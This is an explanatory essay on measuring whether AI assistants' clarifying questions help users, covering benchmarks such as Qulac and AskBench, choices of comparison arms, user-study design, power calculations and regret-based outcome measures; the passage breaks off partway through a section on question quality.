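# Measuring whether clarifying questions help the people who are asked them

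## What clarifying questions do and what accuracy scores miss

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks the user, before or during a task, to learn something missing from the request. People constantly ask each other such questions, and AI assistants built on language models increasingly ask them too. For example, a user who types "find me a hotel in Portland for next weekend" could mean Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine.

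An assistant that answers immediately has to guess which Portland the person means, and it is more likely to guess Oregon, the larger city. If the guess is right, the person has a list of hotels within seconds. If it is wrong, the person has to notice the mistake and rewrite the request. The mistake is fairly easy to notice in a list of addresses, but harder once the assistant has made a booking. An assistant that asks first checks whether the person means Oregon or Maine. Someone still looking at the screen can answer in a word and get the right list, but someone who has left to do other work comes back ten minutes later to find a question instead of hotels. People who meant Oregon probably get the same list they would have gotten without the question.

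The value of a clarifying question depends on how often a guess made without asking would be wrong, how much a wrong guess matters, and how much the question burdens the person. Most published tests record only whether the final answer is correct.

### Terms, and where assistants now ask

The hotel message is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves out information that would change the right answer or action. Every request leaves out a lot, but most of it makes no difference. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the gaps that matter by whether they concern the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on how the work may proceed. They also separate ambiguous information from missing information. In one of their tasks, the complete instruction calls for a precise line count of a file. The ambiguous version calls for a suitable summary, and the version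 with a missing goal names the file without saying what to produce.

Such gaps are common even in questions that researchers wrote or collected as tests. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a benchmark question that doesn't specify which championship, what counts as rich, or when. A language-model classifier flagged about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a widely used test set, and over half of those in FRAMES, another such set, as underspecified.

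An asking policy is the rule, learned or written, by which an assistant decides whether, when and what to ask. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, contains a written one. The assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate". The Model Spec gives the cautionary example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also expects a model that acts on its own to fill in missing details while keeping real-world side effects under control. These two expectations can conflict, and "as appropriate" leaves the balance to judgment. Both assume a mixed-initiative interface, in which either the person or the system may take the next step, including by asking.

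Several products now work this way. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the deep research mode, which reads many sources and writes a report, may ask about the user's goals before it begins. Anthropic's developer documentation for its coding agent describes a tool that lets the model Claude ask the user up to four multiple-choice questions at once. Work then stops until the user answers, however long that takes. The shopping mode in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) opened with questions about budget, the recipient and the features the buyer cared about. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists asking for missing context among the abilities the company is still improving.

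### How an accuracy-only test works

Testing a system that asks questions requires someone to answer them, and the tester cannot know beforehand what the system will ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani, Crestani and Croft, 2019) addresses this by collecting the questions and answers in advance. Its dataset, Qulac, starts from 198 search topics that the TREC search-engine evaluations had already divided into 762 distinct needs, or facets. Each facet stands for a different imaginary user, since two people who search for "dinosaur" may want quite different pages.

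Paid online workers looked up each topic and wrote questions that a helpful system might put to the searcher. Two expert annotators then threw out invalid and duplicate questions and added new ones where a facet lacked them, which left 2,639. Other workers received a topic, one facet and one question, and wrote what a person with that need would reply. If the facet did not settle the matter they marked the question "No answer". The result was 10,277 question-answer pairs. A system under test chooses a question from this bank, receives the stored reply, and ranks web pages again using a mixture of the old words and the new:

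p(w) = α · p(w | query) + (1 − α) · p(w | questions and answers)

Here p(w) is the weight of a word w in the search, and α sets how much weight the original query keeps. The score is the quality of the new ranking for that facet. One measure is mean reciprocal rank. It gives each search 1 if the first relevant page is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages these values over all searches.

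With the original query alone, the score was 0.272. A model trained to choose questions raised it to about 0.36. Rankings improved for 45% of the facets and got worse for 19%. In one failure, the query was "dog heat". The system asked whether the user wanted to know how to care for a dog during heat, and the stored reply was that the user wanted to know what happens when a dog is too hot. The reply was clear, but it shared few words with the relevant pages, and the ranking got much worse.

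Readers often first learn of this work through its largest number, the gain from asking one good question. In their abstract, Aliannejadi and Crestani report that the share of searches with a relevant page in first place rose by over 170%. Their discussion gives 158%, and the scores in their main results table (0.184 and 0.382) give an increase of 107%. In each case they picked the question after seeing which answer helped most. No real system can do this, so the figure is an upper limit on the gain.

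Recent benchmarks replace the stored answers with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and answers the assistant's questions in an automated test. One of these, AskBench, from *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), starts with exam questions in medicine, mathematics, science and general reasoning whose answers are known. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes and hypertension has acute chest pain, and the task is to give the most likely diagnosis from his ECG findings. A language model reduces this to a patient with chest pain and an ECG, and writes a checklist of the details it removed: the age, medical history, sudden onset and ECG pattern.

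The assistant under test receives only the stripped version. The judge, another language model, has the full question, the checklist and the correct answer. If the assistant asks a question, the judge replies as the user and reveals only what the assistant asked for. If the assistant gives a final answer, the judge marks it against the original. The assistant has three turns, and the last must be an answer.

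Zhao and colleagues used the same loop to train a small model to ask clarifying questions, and its accuracy on the stripped questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Two much larger models from the previous year, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, scored 56.7% and 49.5%. Zhao and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of answered items in which the assistant had obtained everything on the checklist before answering. A separate score counts the items in which it kept asking after it had everything.

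Gemini's coverage was only 12.4%. It got more than half of the answers right but rarely collected all the supposedly necessary details, so a sensible guess must have been enough on many items. An audit of 50 of these items by Zhao and colleagues supports this, as it found borderline cases in which the removed information did not strictly decide the answer.

### Why asking scores well

Such a test does not penalize asking questions. In Qulac, the best available question raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.196, while the worst lowered it by only 0.024. That score leaves out the time and effort a person would spend reading and answering the worst question. The training signal in AskBench goes further and rewards a question with 0.8 or 1.0 points if it targets something on the checklist. It deducts 0.8 points for a question that misses the checklist and 2 points for an answer before the last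 turn, whether or not the answer is right.

The simulated patient also always has a useful answer, even to questions that most people would answer with "I don't know". Few real patients could describe the pattern on their own ECG, but the simulated patient can because the pattern is on the checklist. In another AskBench item, a mother brings in her son, who has a swollen abdomen, and the checklist includes whether there is "a positive fluid wave", a sign that a clinician finds by physical examination.

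The simulated user's answers are correct because they come from the text of the original task. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test with requests from computational science, the simulated user may answer only from a hidden, complete version of the request. *LHAW* (2026), which uses long tasks for agents, gives the simulated user the passages removed from the task. The user answers questions about those passages only and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), which uses questions about data tables, looks up the true value and has a language model put it into colloquial words. These tests simulate users because real people are expensive and their answers vary from one run to the next. How closely simulated users resemble real people is a separate problem.

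Huang and colleagues state the assumption openly. The agents in AM-Bench never get a reply to their questions, so the benefit of asking has to be an estimate:

estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it did not. J is 1 if the run succeeded, and F is the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. A run without a question is scored J, and a run with one is scored F, so one vague question about a file name gets credit as if it had recovered all the missing information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes "complete information restoration", and they chose it so that no particular style of answering would bias the comparison between systems. They measure only the machine's resource use, in turns and tokens (the units of text a model processes).

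Even on these generous terms, asking would not have prevented most constraint violations. When the instructions left a constraint out or made it unclear, agents finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. The formula can help only where an agent asked, so agents presumably rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect.

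Scores depend on the choice of test items. Every stripped question in AskBench has something missing, so an assistant that always opens with a question is never wrong to do so. Zhao and colleagues also tested their model on IN3, which mixes vague tasks with clear ones. Before training, the model answered all the clear tasks directly. After training, it answered only 62.5% of them directly and asked needless questions on the rest. The published scores on the clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight such tasks, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues treat the needless questions as a "secondary" matter of efficiency that developers can tune, but these questions may be the main thing a user notices.

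A test's rules can turn a good answer into a failure. Half of AskBench's questions leave nothing out but contain a confident false claim, which the assistant should correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84% of these right under the ordinary rules. In a stricter version, the first message must ask something and may not attempt a solution. Gemini got 1% under those rules, having answered at once in 387 of 400 cases. Zhao and colleagues offer the strict version as a stress test and say that it does not represent natural conversation, but a reader who saw only the second score would conclude that the model was very bad at these problems.

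### What the score leaves out

Accuracy scores don't measure the effort of answering a clarifying question. The person has to read the question, work out what information the assistant needs, perhaps look something up, and reply. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that answering plain-text questions felt needlessly slow, which led the company to build a multiple-choice tool for its coding agent, but it gives no measurements.

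A clarifying question also interrupts whatever else the person is doing. A simulated user has no other work, so asking it a question halfway through an hour-long task is no more disruptive than asking at the start.

Clarifying questions may also change how much people trust the result and how carefully they check it. There is some evidence that people check less after such an exchange, and grading only the assistant's answer does not measure whether the user would have caught a mistake.

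Finally, most everyday requests don't have one right answer for everybody, as exam questions do. A hotel in the correct Portland can still be too expensive for the traveller, or too far from the friend they are visiting. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of personalization among AskBench's limits, and a test that takes its answers from an exam key can't check whether a response suits a particular person's preferences.

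## Choosing what to compare the questions with

Whether a clarifying question helps depends on what the assistant would otherwise have done. Suppose an assistant asks which Portland a traveller means and then lists the right hotels. The question helped if the assistant would otherwise have silently guessed the wrong city, but it wasted the traveller's time if the assistant would otherwise have identified the city from a train ticket to Maine in the traveller's email. Evaluators therefore have to specify the alternative before they can report a benefit. Researchers call each version of the assistant in such a comparison an arm.

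| Instead of asking first, the assistant | With the Portland request | What the contrast with asking first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| answers at once | lists Oregon hotels without comment | the full effect of the question |
| answers and states its assumption | lists Oregon hotels and notes that it assumed Oregon | what the question adds when the user can see the guess |
| answers first and asks afterwards | lists Oregon hotels, then asks whether the user meant Maine | the effect of making the user reply before seeing a result |
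| looks the information up | checks the user's calendar for the destination | what the user's reply adds to information already within reach |
| acts and lets the user correct it | reserves a refundable room in Oregon and changes it on request | the effect of preventing a mistake instead of repairing it |

### The rival arms

Answering immediately is the natural baseline because most models do it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models typically answered more than 95% of questions, including ambiguous ones. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

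Some immediate answers state an assumption and proceed, while others show no awareness of a gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, puts these in separate categories, with a third for responses that ask. An evaluator who combines the two kinds of immediate answer into one baseline is comparing questions with a mixture whose proportions may change with the next version of the model. It is better to instruct the baseline assistant to give only one kind, then check that it did.

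A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it and can act on it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes a user study where people could edit the assistant's assumptions in one version but not in the baseline. One participant tended to "just go with it" when the assumptions were fixed, but was more critical of them when they were editable. Fixed and editable assumptions should probably be tested in separate arms.

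An assistant can also cover several interpretations in one answer, for example by listing hotels in both cities. In *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026), people chose whether to answer, list the possibilities or ask for clarification in response to each of 200 questions about photographs. Their choices matched the dataset's labels on 98 of the 100 questions that were clear or could be resolved from the picture, but on only 64 of the 100 labelled for listing or asking. Much of the disagreement concerned pictures with three or four plausible targets, so listing is a strong alternative to asking when there are only a few possibilities.

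An assistant that answers first and asks afterwards ends up with the same information as one that asks first, so comparing the two isolates the effect of timing. If the assistant assumes Portland means the city in Oregon, a user who meant Oregon can ignore the late question, while one who meant Maine has to discard a list but can see immediately what went wrong. Evaluators need to count responses that both answer and ask as a separate category, or the scoring rule will determine which arm they end up in.

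How well the look-up arm performs depends on the assistant's search. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn from months of past interactions how simulated users like to be helped, including when they want to be consulted. Agents with retrieval-based memory chose the preferred behaviour no more accurately than agents with no memory. If the look-up arm used a memory that poor, asking would seem more valuable than it is. Evaluators should therefore report how often the look-up found the right information.

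Letting the assistant act and then accept corrections is a suitable comparison only when the user will notice its mistakes and can undo them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a question-answering test with two versions, one in which the first answer was final and one in which a simulated user could correct it. Both questions and corrections counted as effort, so the comparison included the work of correcting an assistant that acted without asking. The test also had an arm that received the correct answer in advance. This arm sets an upper limit on performance, and if direct answers already come close to it, no question can add much.

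### One question or a whole asking policy

The effect of a question is the difference it makes to the requests on which the assistant asks it. The effect of an asking policy is the average difference over everything people send, including the requests on which the assistant stays silent. If the assistant asks on a share s of requests, then:

policy effect = s · (mean effect where it asks) + (1 − s) · (mean effect where it stays silent)

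The second term is zero if the silent assistant answers exactly as the baseline would. Its answers may differ, because training a model to ask can also change how it answers. People who are used to an assistant that asks might also assume from its silence that it has understood them, and check its answers less.

The two effects can differ greatly. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) restricted a small language model to one strategy at a time and scored how closely the words of its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions about financial documents, always asking raised the score on ambiguous questions from 52.3 to 62.7 and lowered it on clear ones from 71.5 to 68.9. Half of the questions were ambiguous, so the overall gain was about 4 points. On a set of general-knowledge questions,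 two thirds of them ambiguous, always asking raised the score by 2.0 points on the ambiguous questions and lowered it by 3.7 on the clear ones, for an overall gain of less than a tenth of a point.

By these scores, always asking improves the average if more than about 20% of requests are ambiguous for the financial questions, or about 65% for the general-knowledge questions. The real thresholds are higher because these figures ignore the user's effort. A test set for a policy should contain clear and unclear requests in roughly the proportions that real users send, or the evaluator should report the two groups separately and weight them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compares a single answer covering several interpretations with a clarifying-question procedure, but it uses only ambiguous requests, so its results are informative about questions but can't evaluate a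 policy that must also handle clear requests.

Berant and colleagues also trained a policy that asks selectively. On the clear financial questions, which had nothing to clarify, it beat the untrained model's direct answers by 8 points. Most of that gain probably came from the training itself. They also included a fairer baseline, a model trained to answer directly. Against it, the selective policy's advantage on the ambiguous questions shrinks from 13.5 points to 8.2. The baseline model still asked for clarification or gave several answers on some questions, so it isn't a pure test of answering directly.

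Rules that suppress needless questions can also remove useful ones. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) studies an agent that turns written engineering briefs into structural designs. When the agent was allowed to ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that had left nothing out. The researchers then limited it to questions about details it had marked as assumed. This eliminated the 45 questions but also lost three correct outcomes, because the agent did not ask about items it had marked.

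It also helps to compare a selective policy with one that always asks, because this can show how many questions are unnecessary. In a simulated cooking task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied almost as many of the user's preferences as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Comparing the system only with an assistant that never asked would not have shown this.

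### Replaying the same task with and without the question

The most direct way to measure one question's effect is to run the same task from the same moment twice, once with the question and once without. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, use such pairs to train agents. They stop at some point in a conversation and fix everything said so far, the simulated user's hidden goal and the version of the agent. In one branch, the agent has to obtain a particular piece of information, such as the latest acceptable arrival time, and then carries on with the reply. In the other, it carries on as it sees fit. They run each branch several times and score the finished tasks:

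value of the question = mean score with the question − mean score without it

Suppose the agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user, but the agent will book the same flight whatever the answer. Asking when the user needs to arrive can change which flight the agent books.

Both branches need the same hidden goal, because one user's wishes may be easier to satisfy than another's, and the same agent, because the value of a reply depends on which agent uses it. If the task is to predict a coin toss and the reply reveals the result, an agent that uses the reply will be right every time instead of half the time, while one that ignores it gains nothing. A question's value can therefore change as the agent learns. When the researchers stopped updating the component that predicts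 this value but kept training the agent, average scores were 1.3 to 6.7 points lower in all six settings they tested.

In CLEAT's second branch, the agent may still ask questions of its own, so the difference between the branches estimates what a particular question adds to the agent's normal behaviour. To estimate what the question adds to a direct answer, the evaluator would have to block all questions in the second branch.

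Paired replay also needs many runs. The random errors of the two averages combine:

variance of the difference = σ²(with) / K(with) + σ²(without) / K(without)

Here σ² is the variance of a single run's score and K is the number of runs. If a task succeeds about half the time in either branch, σ² is 0.25. With four runs of each branch, the standard error is about 35 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 200 runs of each. An evaluator can average over many tasks with a few runs each, but shouldn't rank individual questions from so few runs.

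People can't take part in such a replay, because someone who has answered a question can't forget it. All of CLEAT's users were simulated, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated continuations are difficult in live use. With real people, an evaluator can wait until the assistant has written a question, then have the software randomly either show it or withhold it and make the assistant answer the request. Averaged over many people, the difference in outcomes between the two groups is the effect of the questions on the requests where this policy would ask. Without randomization, comparing conversations that contain questions with those that don't is misleading, since the assistant has probably asked about the harder requests.

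### Separating being consulted from getting a better answer

Asking clarifying questions involves the person in the task and gives the assistant information it can use to tailor its answer. Either could change how people treat the answer. In an experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), people accepted more faulty answers after clarifying questions. Their paper, *Is That Clear?*, notes that the design did not separate these two effects.

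A two-by-two experiment could do so. The following design is a proposal made here, not a published study. It varies independently whether the assistant asks and whether the answer follows the person's preferences:

| | Answer follows the preferences | Answer ignores the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | the usual clarifying exchange | the assistant asks, then disregards the reply |
| Assistant does not ask | the assistant uses preferences from an earlier questionnaire | the direct-answer baseline |

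The difference between the rows is the effect of being consulted, and the difference between the columns is the effect of a better fit. If people accept more faulty answers after being asked, even when the answer disregards their replies, then being consulted is itself making them scrutinize answers less. If they accept more faulty answers only when the fit is better, an assistant with a good memory could cause the same problem without asking anything. The two factors may also interact, because being consulted and then ignored could be worse than never being consulted.

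The earlier questionnaire is the main practical difficulty, because it also asks people about their preferences. Everyone should complete it, including the baseline group, preferably some days earlier and among unrelated questions. Preferences may change in the meantime, which would make the assistant's answers less suited to the people it doesn't ask. Researchers can check for this by asking about preferences again after recording the main outcomes.

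It is also hard to ignore a preference without skewing the comparison. Zheng and colleagues offered two options for each preference and picked one at random for people who received no questions. A random choice matches the person's preference about half the time, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Always choosing the opposite option avoids this, but then the experiment measures the effect of a bad match, and more people will notice that the assistant ignored their answers. Researchers shouldn't exclude the people who notice, because only those who were asked and then ignored can notice, and excluding them would make the groups no longer comparable.

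The design also deceives people, since some of them answer questions in the false belief that their replies will matter. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a milder practice, in which researchers told participants only afterwards that the study was about privacy. The two-by-two design goes further and needs an ethics committee's approval, a consent form that says some details will be withheld and covers the reuse of questionnaire answers, and a full explanation afterwards with the chance to withdraw one's data. Suitable tasks include an imaginary hotel booking but not a question about the participant's own medication.

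### Running the comparison with people

In a between-participants design, each person uses one version of the assistant. In a within-participants design, each person uses all of them, so stable differences between people don't affect the comparison and the study usually needs fewer participants. Its weakness is carry-over from one version to the next. After the assistant asks someone about their budget, they may mention a budget in their next request. A direct-answer baseline that comes second would then receive better requests than it would in normal use.

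Counterbalancing means varying the order so that each version comes first equally often. It balances out the effects of general practice and fatigue, but not carry-over that runs mainly in one direction, as it probably does here. The privacy study left one to four days between sessions and swapped the tasks, but everyone used the plain chatbot first and the version with a privacy panel second. This order kept the panel from influencing the plain sessions, but any effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the panel. A between-participants design is usually safer for clarifying questions. If the aim is to test whether questions teach people to write better requests, carry-over is the effect to measure, and each group should use its version for several weeks.

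Tasks need balancing too, as some are easier than others. In a between-participants study, Zheng and colleagues wrote 18 schedules that varied which scenarios a person saw, in what order, and where the planted fault was. Both groups used the same schedules, so every fault appeared equally often with and without questions. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) describes a within-participants study that used a Graeco-Latin square, a grid that balances which assistant is paired with which task, as well as the order of both. The study also gave the assistants neutral planet names, so that participants couldn't guess what the researchers expected of each one.

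When researchers assign the tasks, they can plant errors and know the right answer, but the missing information may matter little to participants. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants sent a prewritten request, so the experiment couldn't measure how questions affect the way people write requests. Having participants bring their own tasks solves both problems, but then researchers have no answer key and each participant's task is different.

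Payment also affects behaviour. In *ChatBench* (2025), which compared people working alone with people using a chatbot, participants earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer. Zheng and colleagues promised £0.20 for careful answers and never mentioned errors. Paying for correct answers may make people check more than they would at home, which would hide a loss of vigilance.

The versions being compared should differ only in whether the assistant asks clarifying questions. In one health study, the interface also changed, so it is unclear which change caused the results. Zheng and colleagues showed both groups about ten seconds of simulated searching before the answer and kept all answers to about 200 words. Evaluators should also check for buttons that appear in only one version, and for answers that are shorter after a clarifying question because the assistant no longer has to cover several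 possibilities.

Studies of this kind often record twenty or more outcomes. If none of twenty independent outcomes truly differs, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction reduces this risk. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

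The result depends on which tests the researcher groups together. A smallest p-value of 0.01 passes in a group of three, where the threshold is 0.017, but fails in a group of twenty, where it is 0.0025. Zheng and colleagues applied the correction separately within groups of related measures, which is reasonable if researchers choose the groups before they see the data. Researchers should fix these groups in a preregistration (a dated public plan), along with the main outcome, the comparison arm, the rules for excluding people and the sample size.

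### How many people the comparison needs

Zheng and colleagues found that people accepted 39% of faulty answers without clarifying questions and 52% with them. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the 5% significance level. The usual formula for the number of independent responses in each arm is:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

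Here p₁ is 0.39, p₂ is 0.52 and p̄ is their average, 0.455. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. The numerator is about 3.87 and the denominator is 0.0169, so each arm needs about 230 responses.

Two responses from one person are not independent, because someone who checks one answer carefully will probably check the next. With m responses per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With two responses per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.3, so each arm needs about 300 responses from 150 people. A pilot study should check the assumed correlation, because at 0.5 each arm would need about 173 people.

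Zheng and colleagues showed two faulty answers to each participant, with 90 people per arm. Under the same assumptions, a study of that size has slightly less than a 60% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. Studies with low power tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the true difference may well be smaller. If it is half as large, a new study would need about 590 people per arm.

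With the same 300 people split across its four groups, the two-by-two experiment can detect a 13-point average effect of being asked. To test whether the two factors interact, the researcher needs about 1,200 people to detect that asking has a 13-point larger effect when the answer fits than when it doesn't.

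## Checking whether the result suits the user better

Two travellers looking for a hotel in Portland, Maine, may want different kinds of hotel. To find out whether a clarifying question helped them, an evaluator has to know what each wanted and how close the assistant came to it. The evaluator can check the result against the person's own constraints, calculate regret, ask the person to choose blind between two results, or record what the person corrects afterwards.

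### Meeting the person's own constraints

The simplest method is to have people list their requirements and preferences before they use the assistant. A traveller might require a room under $180 that accepts dogs, and prefer one within walking distance of a friend. The evaluator then records whether the hotel meets every requirement and, separately, what share of the preferences it meets. Combining the two into a single percentage would give the same score to a hotel that is too far from the friend and one that doesn't accept dogs.

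The list shouldn't come from the conversation with the assistant. An assistant that asks about the budget will usually respect the figure it gets, so scoring it against that figure mostly tests whether it can follow instructions. The figure may also be wrong. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, found that 12–17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. A system that followed those answers would have moved away from the right product.

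People also change their minds, sometimes because of the questions. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, a dissertation on assistants that write short documents, Tix (2024) reports that 49 of 65 participants agreed that the questions made them think about their request in new ways. Tix also dropped a rating of how closely each document matched what the person had hoped for, because some people valued documents that departed from their original idea.

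It is therefore worth collecting the list again after people have seen the result, and scoring the result against both versions. If questions improve the score only on the later list, they may have reminded people of something important, such as parking, or steered them towards whatever the assistant asked about. Asking for the list again a few days later can help distinguish these explanations.

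### Regret

A constraint list treats a narrow miss and a bad one alike. Regret measures the size of the miss. It is the value of the best available option to this user minus the value of the one the assistant delivered:

regret = u(best available) − u(delivered)

Here u is the value the user places on an option. Suppose three travellers each rate every hotel on a shortlist from 0 to 100, without knowing which ones the assistant picked.

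| Traveller | Best hotel on the list | Hotel from direct answer | Hotel after a question | Regret, direct answer | Regret, after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 55 | 80 | 35 | 10 |
| Ben | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 70 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Average regret is 15 points with direct answers and 10 after a question, so asking reduces regret by 5 points per person, before accounting for the time and effort of answering. An accuracy score would not show this improvement because, with or without the question, only Ben gets the best hotel. The average also doesn't show that Chloe did worse after the question, perhaps because she asked to be near the harbour and forgot that it would be noisy. Evaluators should report how many people end up with higher regret as well as the mean.

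When the same person rates both results, the rating of the best hotel cancels out of the comparison. Ana's regret falls by 25 points, which is just the difference between her ratings of 80 and 55. The best hotel's rating still shows how much room for improvement remains. It matters more in a between-participants experiment, where one group may happen to include more people like Chloe, who didn't like any of the hotels much.

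The evaluator has to fix the list of options in advance, since adding one superb hotel would raise everyone's regret even if the assistant stayed the same. If people rate only a few options, they may never see the best one, which would make the calculated regret too low. Rating errors tend to make it too high, because the highest-rated option is often one the person happened to overrate. People also use rating scales differently. Dividing regret by the gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings makes it easier to compare across people, but exaggerates small differences for someone who finds all the hotels much the same.

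### Choosing blind between two results

Regret is hard to calculate for written work because nobody can list every possible version of a letter. The evaluator can instead produce one version with the person's answers and one without, hide which is which, and ask the person which they prefer.

Tix's research began with a pilot study, written up with Binsted in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*. Eight people requested short documents, answered three follow-up questions each time, and then rated two versions from 1 to 5. Over 14 runs, the version using their answers averaged 4.46 for closeness to what they had hoped for, against 4.08 for the version using only the request. Usefulness averaged 3.77 against 3.69, and overall quality averaged 4.31 for both. Most ratings fell between 3 and 5, and people who voiced a clear preference often gave both documents the same score. Participants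 also had to rate the first document before seeing the second.

For the main experiment, Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, put the documents side by side in random order. Participants brought their own requests, which ranged from a letter to the parents of a school robotics club to a divorce letter for a cat. One of three language models, chosen at random, asked three questions and wrote both versions. In all, 65 people judged 71 pairs:

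| | Version using the answers | Version using only the request | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer overall | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful as it stands | 40 | 22 | 9 |

Excluding ties, the version using the answers was preferred in 62% of the 66 overall choices, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 73%. Tix reports one-sided p-values of 0.028 for overall preference and 0.016 for usefulness. A one-sided test counts only results in favour of the questions as evidence against chance. A two-sided test that splits the ties evenly gives about 0.07 and 0.04. The questions probably improved the documents, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest, and the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

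The design may have favoured the version with answers. People who have spent several minutes answering questions may want to believe the effort was worthwhile, and may favour the document that shows its results. Hiding the labels also couldn't fully blind participants, because they could recognize their own words. Some worked out that only one version used their answers, and one complained that the other document "does not take adequate note of the answers".

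An evaluator could measure this bias with a placebo. After some participants answer the questions, the software would show them two documents that both ignore their answers, with one chosen at random and labelled as using them. If people choose the labelled document 60% of the time, believing that it used their answers has raised its share by 10 percentage points from the 50% expected by chance. This deception needs the same ethical safeguards as the two-by-two experiment. A gentler option is to repeat the choice a week later, when people may remember less of what they typed.

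Tix also told the model to include "creative original insights" in the version with answers but not in the other, because pilot participants had complained that the documents written with answers merely repeated their own words. Some of the preference may therefore be due to better prompting. People abandoned 14 of the 89 requests, and Tix discarded these. If the questions drove some people away, the remaining participants were unusually tolerant of questions.

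A blind choice doesn't measure how much better the preferred document is. Someone who barely prefers it counts the same as someone who finds the alternative useless. Asking people how much extra work they would do to get their preferred version would give a rough idea.

### What people correct afterwards

Corrections show where a result failed to suit the user, if the evaluator sorts them by cause. A person may supply a missing fact, remove something the assistant invented, repeat an instruction it ignored, change their mind, or polish the wording. Clarifying questions mainly target missing facts and the details the assistant invents in their place. One of Tix's participants objected to a document written without answers to clarifying questions because it described a costume party, and they had never said it was one. Other participants complained that the version written with answers was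 longer than they had asked for, which more questions would not have fixed.

Suppose people make two corrections per document whether or not the assistant asks questions. If they mostly supply missing facts when it doesn't ask and mostly polish the wording when it does, the questions have helped even though the number of corrections is the same. Two coders should classify the corrections independently, without knowing whether the assistant asked questions, and the evaluator should report how often the coders agree.

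A person may make few corrections because the result fits, but also because they missed a fault or gave up. More corrections can be a good sign, because people may only bother to improve a draft they find promising. It helps to also save the final version and check it against the person's constraints.

In the main experiment, Tix also let people revise each document up to three times with further instructions. They revised at least one document in 36 of the 71 cases and then chose again. They preferred the version with answers in 18 cases, preferred the other in 13, and had no preference in 5. On usefulness, they favored the version with answers in 13 cases, the other in 12, and neither in 11. Much of the questions' advantage seems to disappear when people can ask for changes, though a moderate advantage could easily go undetected with only 36 cases.

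The comparison after revision is also biased against the questions, as Tix acknowledges. Everyone had already read them, so people could use the same ideas when correcting the document written without answers. Someone using an ordinary direct-answer assistant would not have seen the questions. A between-participants experiment avoids this problem, but each person then sees only one document and can't choose between two.

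The result after revision also varied with the language model. People whose documents came from GPT-4 Turbo still preferred the version with answers (p = 0.048, in one of several subgroup comparisons), while those with GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the version without them. Tix's dissertation suggests that the stronger model made better use of the answers, since people found the questions about equally thought-provoking whichever model wrote them. Both models are now old, so the size of the difference matters less than the possibility that a good question doesn't help when the assistant can't use the answer.

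### Good questions and bad ones

All of these measures combine the effect of asking a question with the effect of the question's quality. An older web search experiment separated the two by varying the quality of the questions. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) report that good questions improved people's search performance, while mediocre and poor ones harmed it. The detailed figures are in Zou's doctoral thesis, *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (2021).

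The participants were 106 students and staff from two universities, most of them in science or computing. Each chose from five search tasks, such as finding out about the facilities at an airport, and bookmarked the pages that seemed relevant. On most searches, a clarifying question with up to five clickable answers appeared above the results. Clicking an answer ran a new search.

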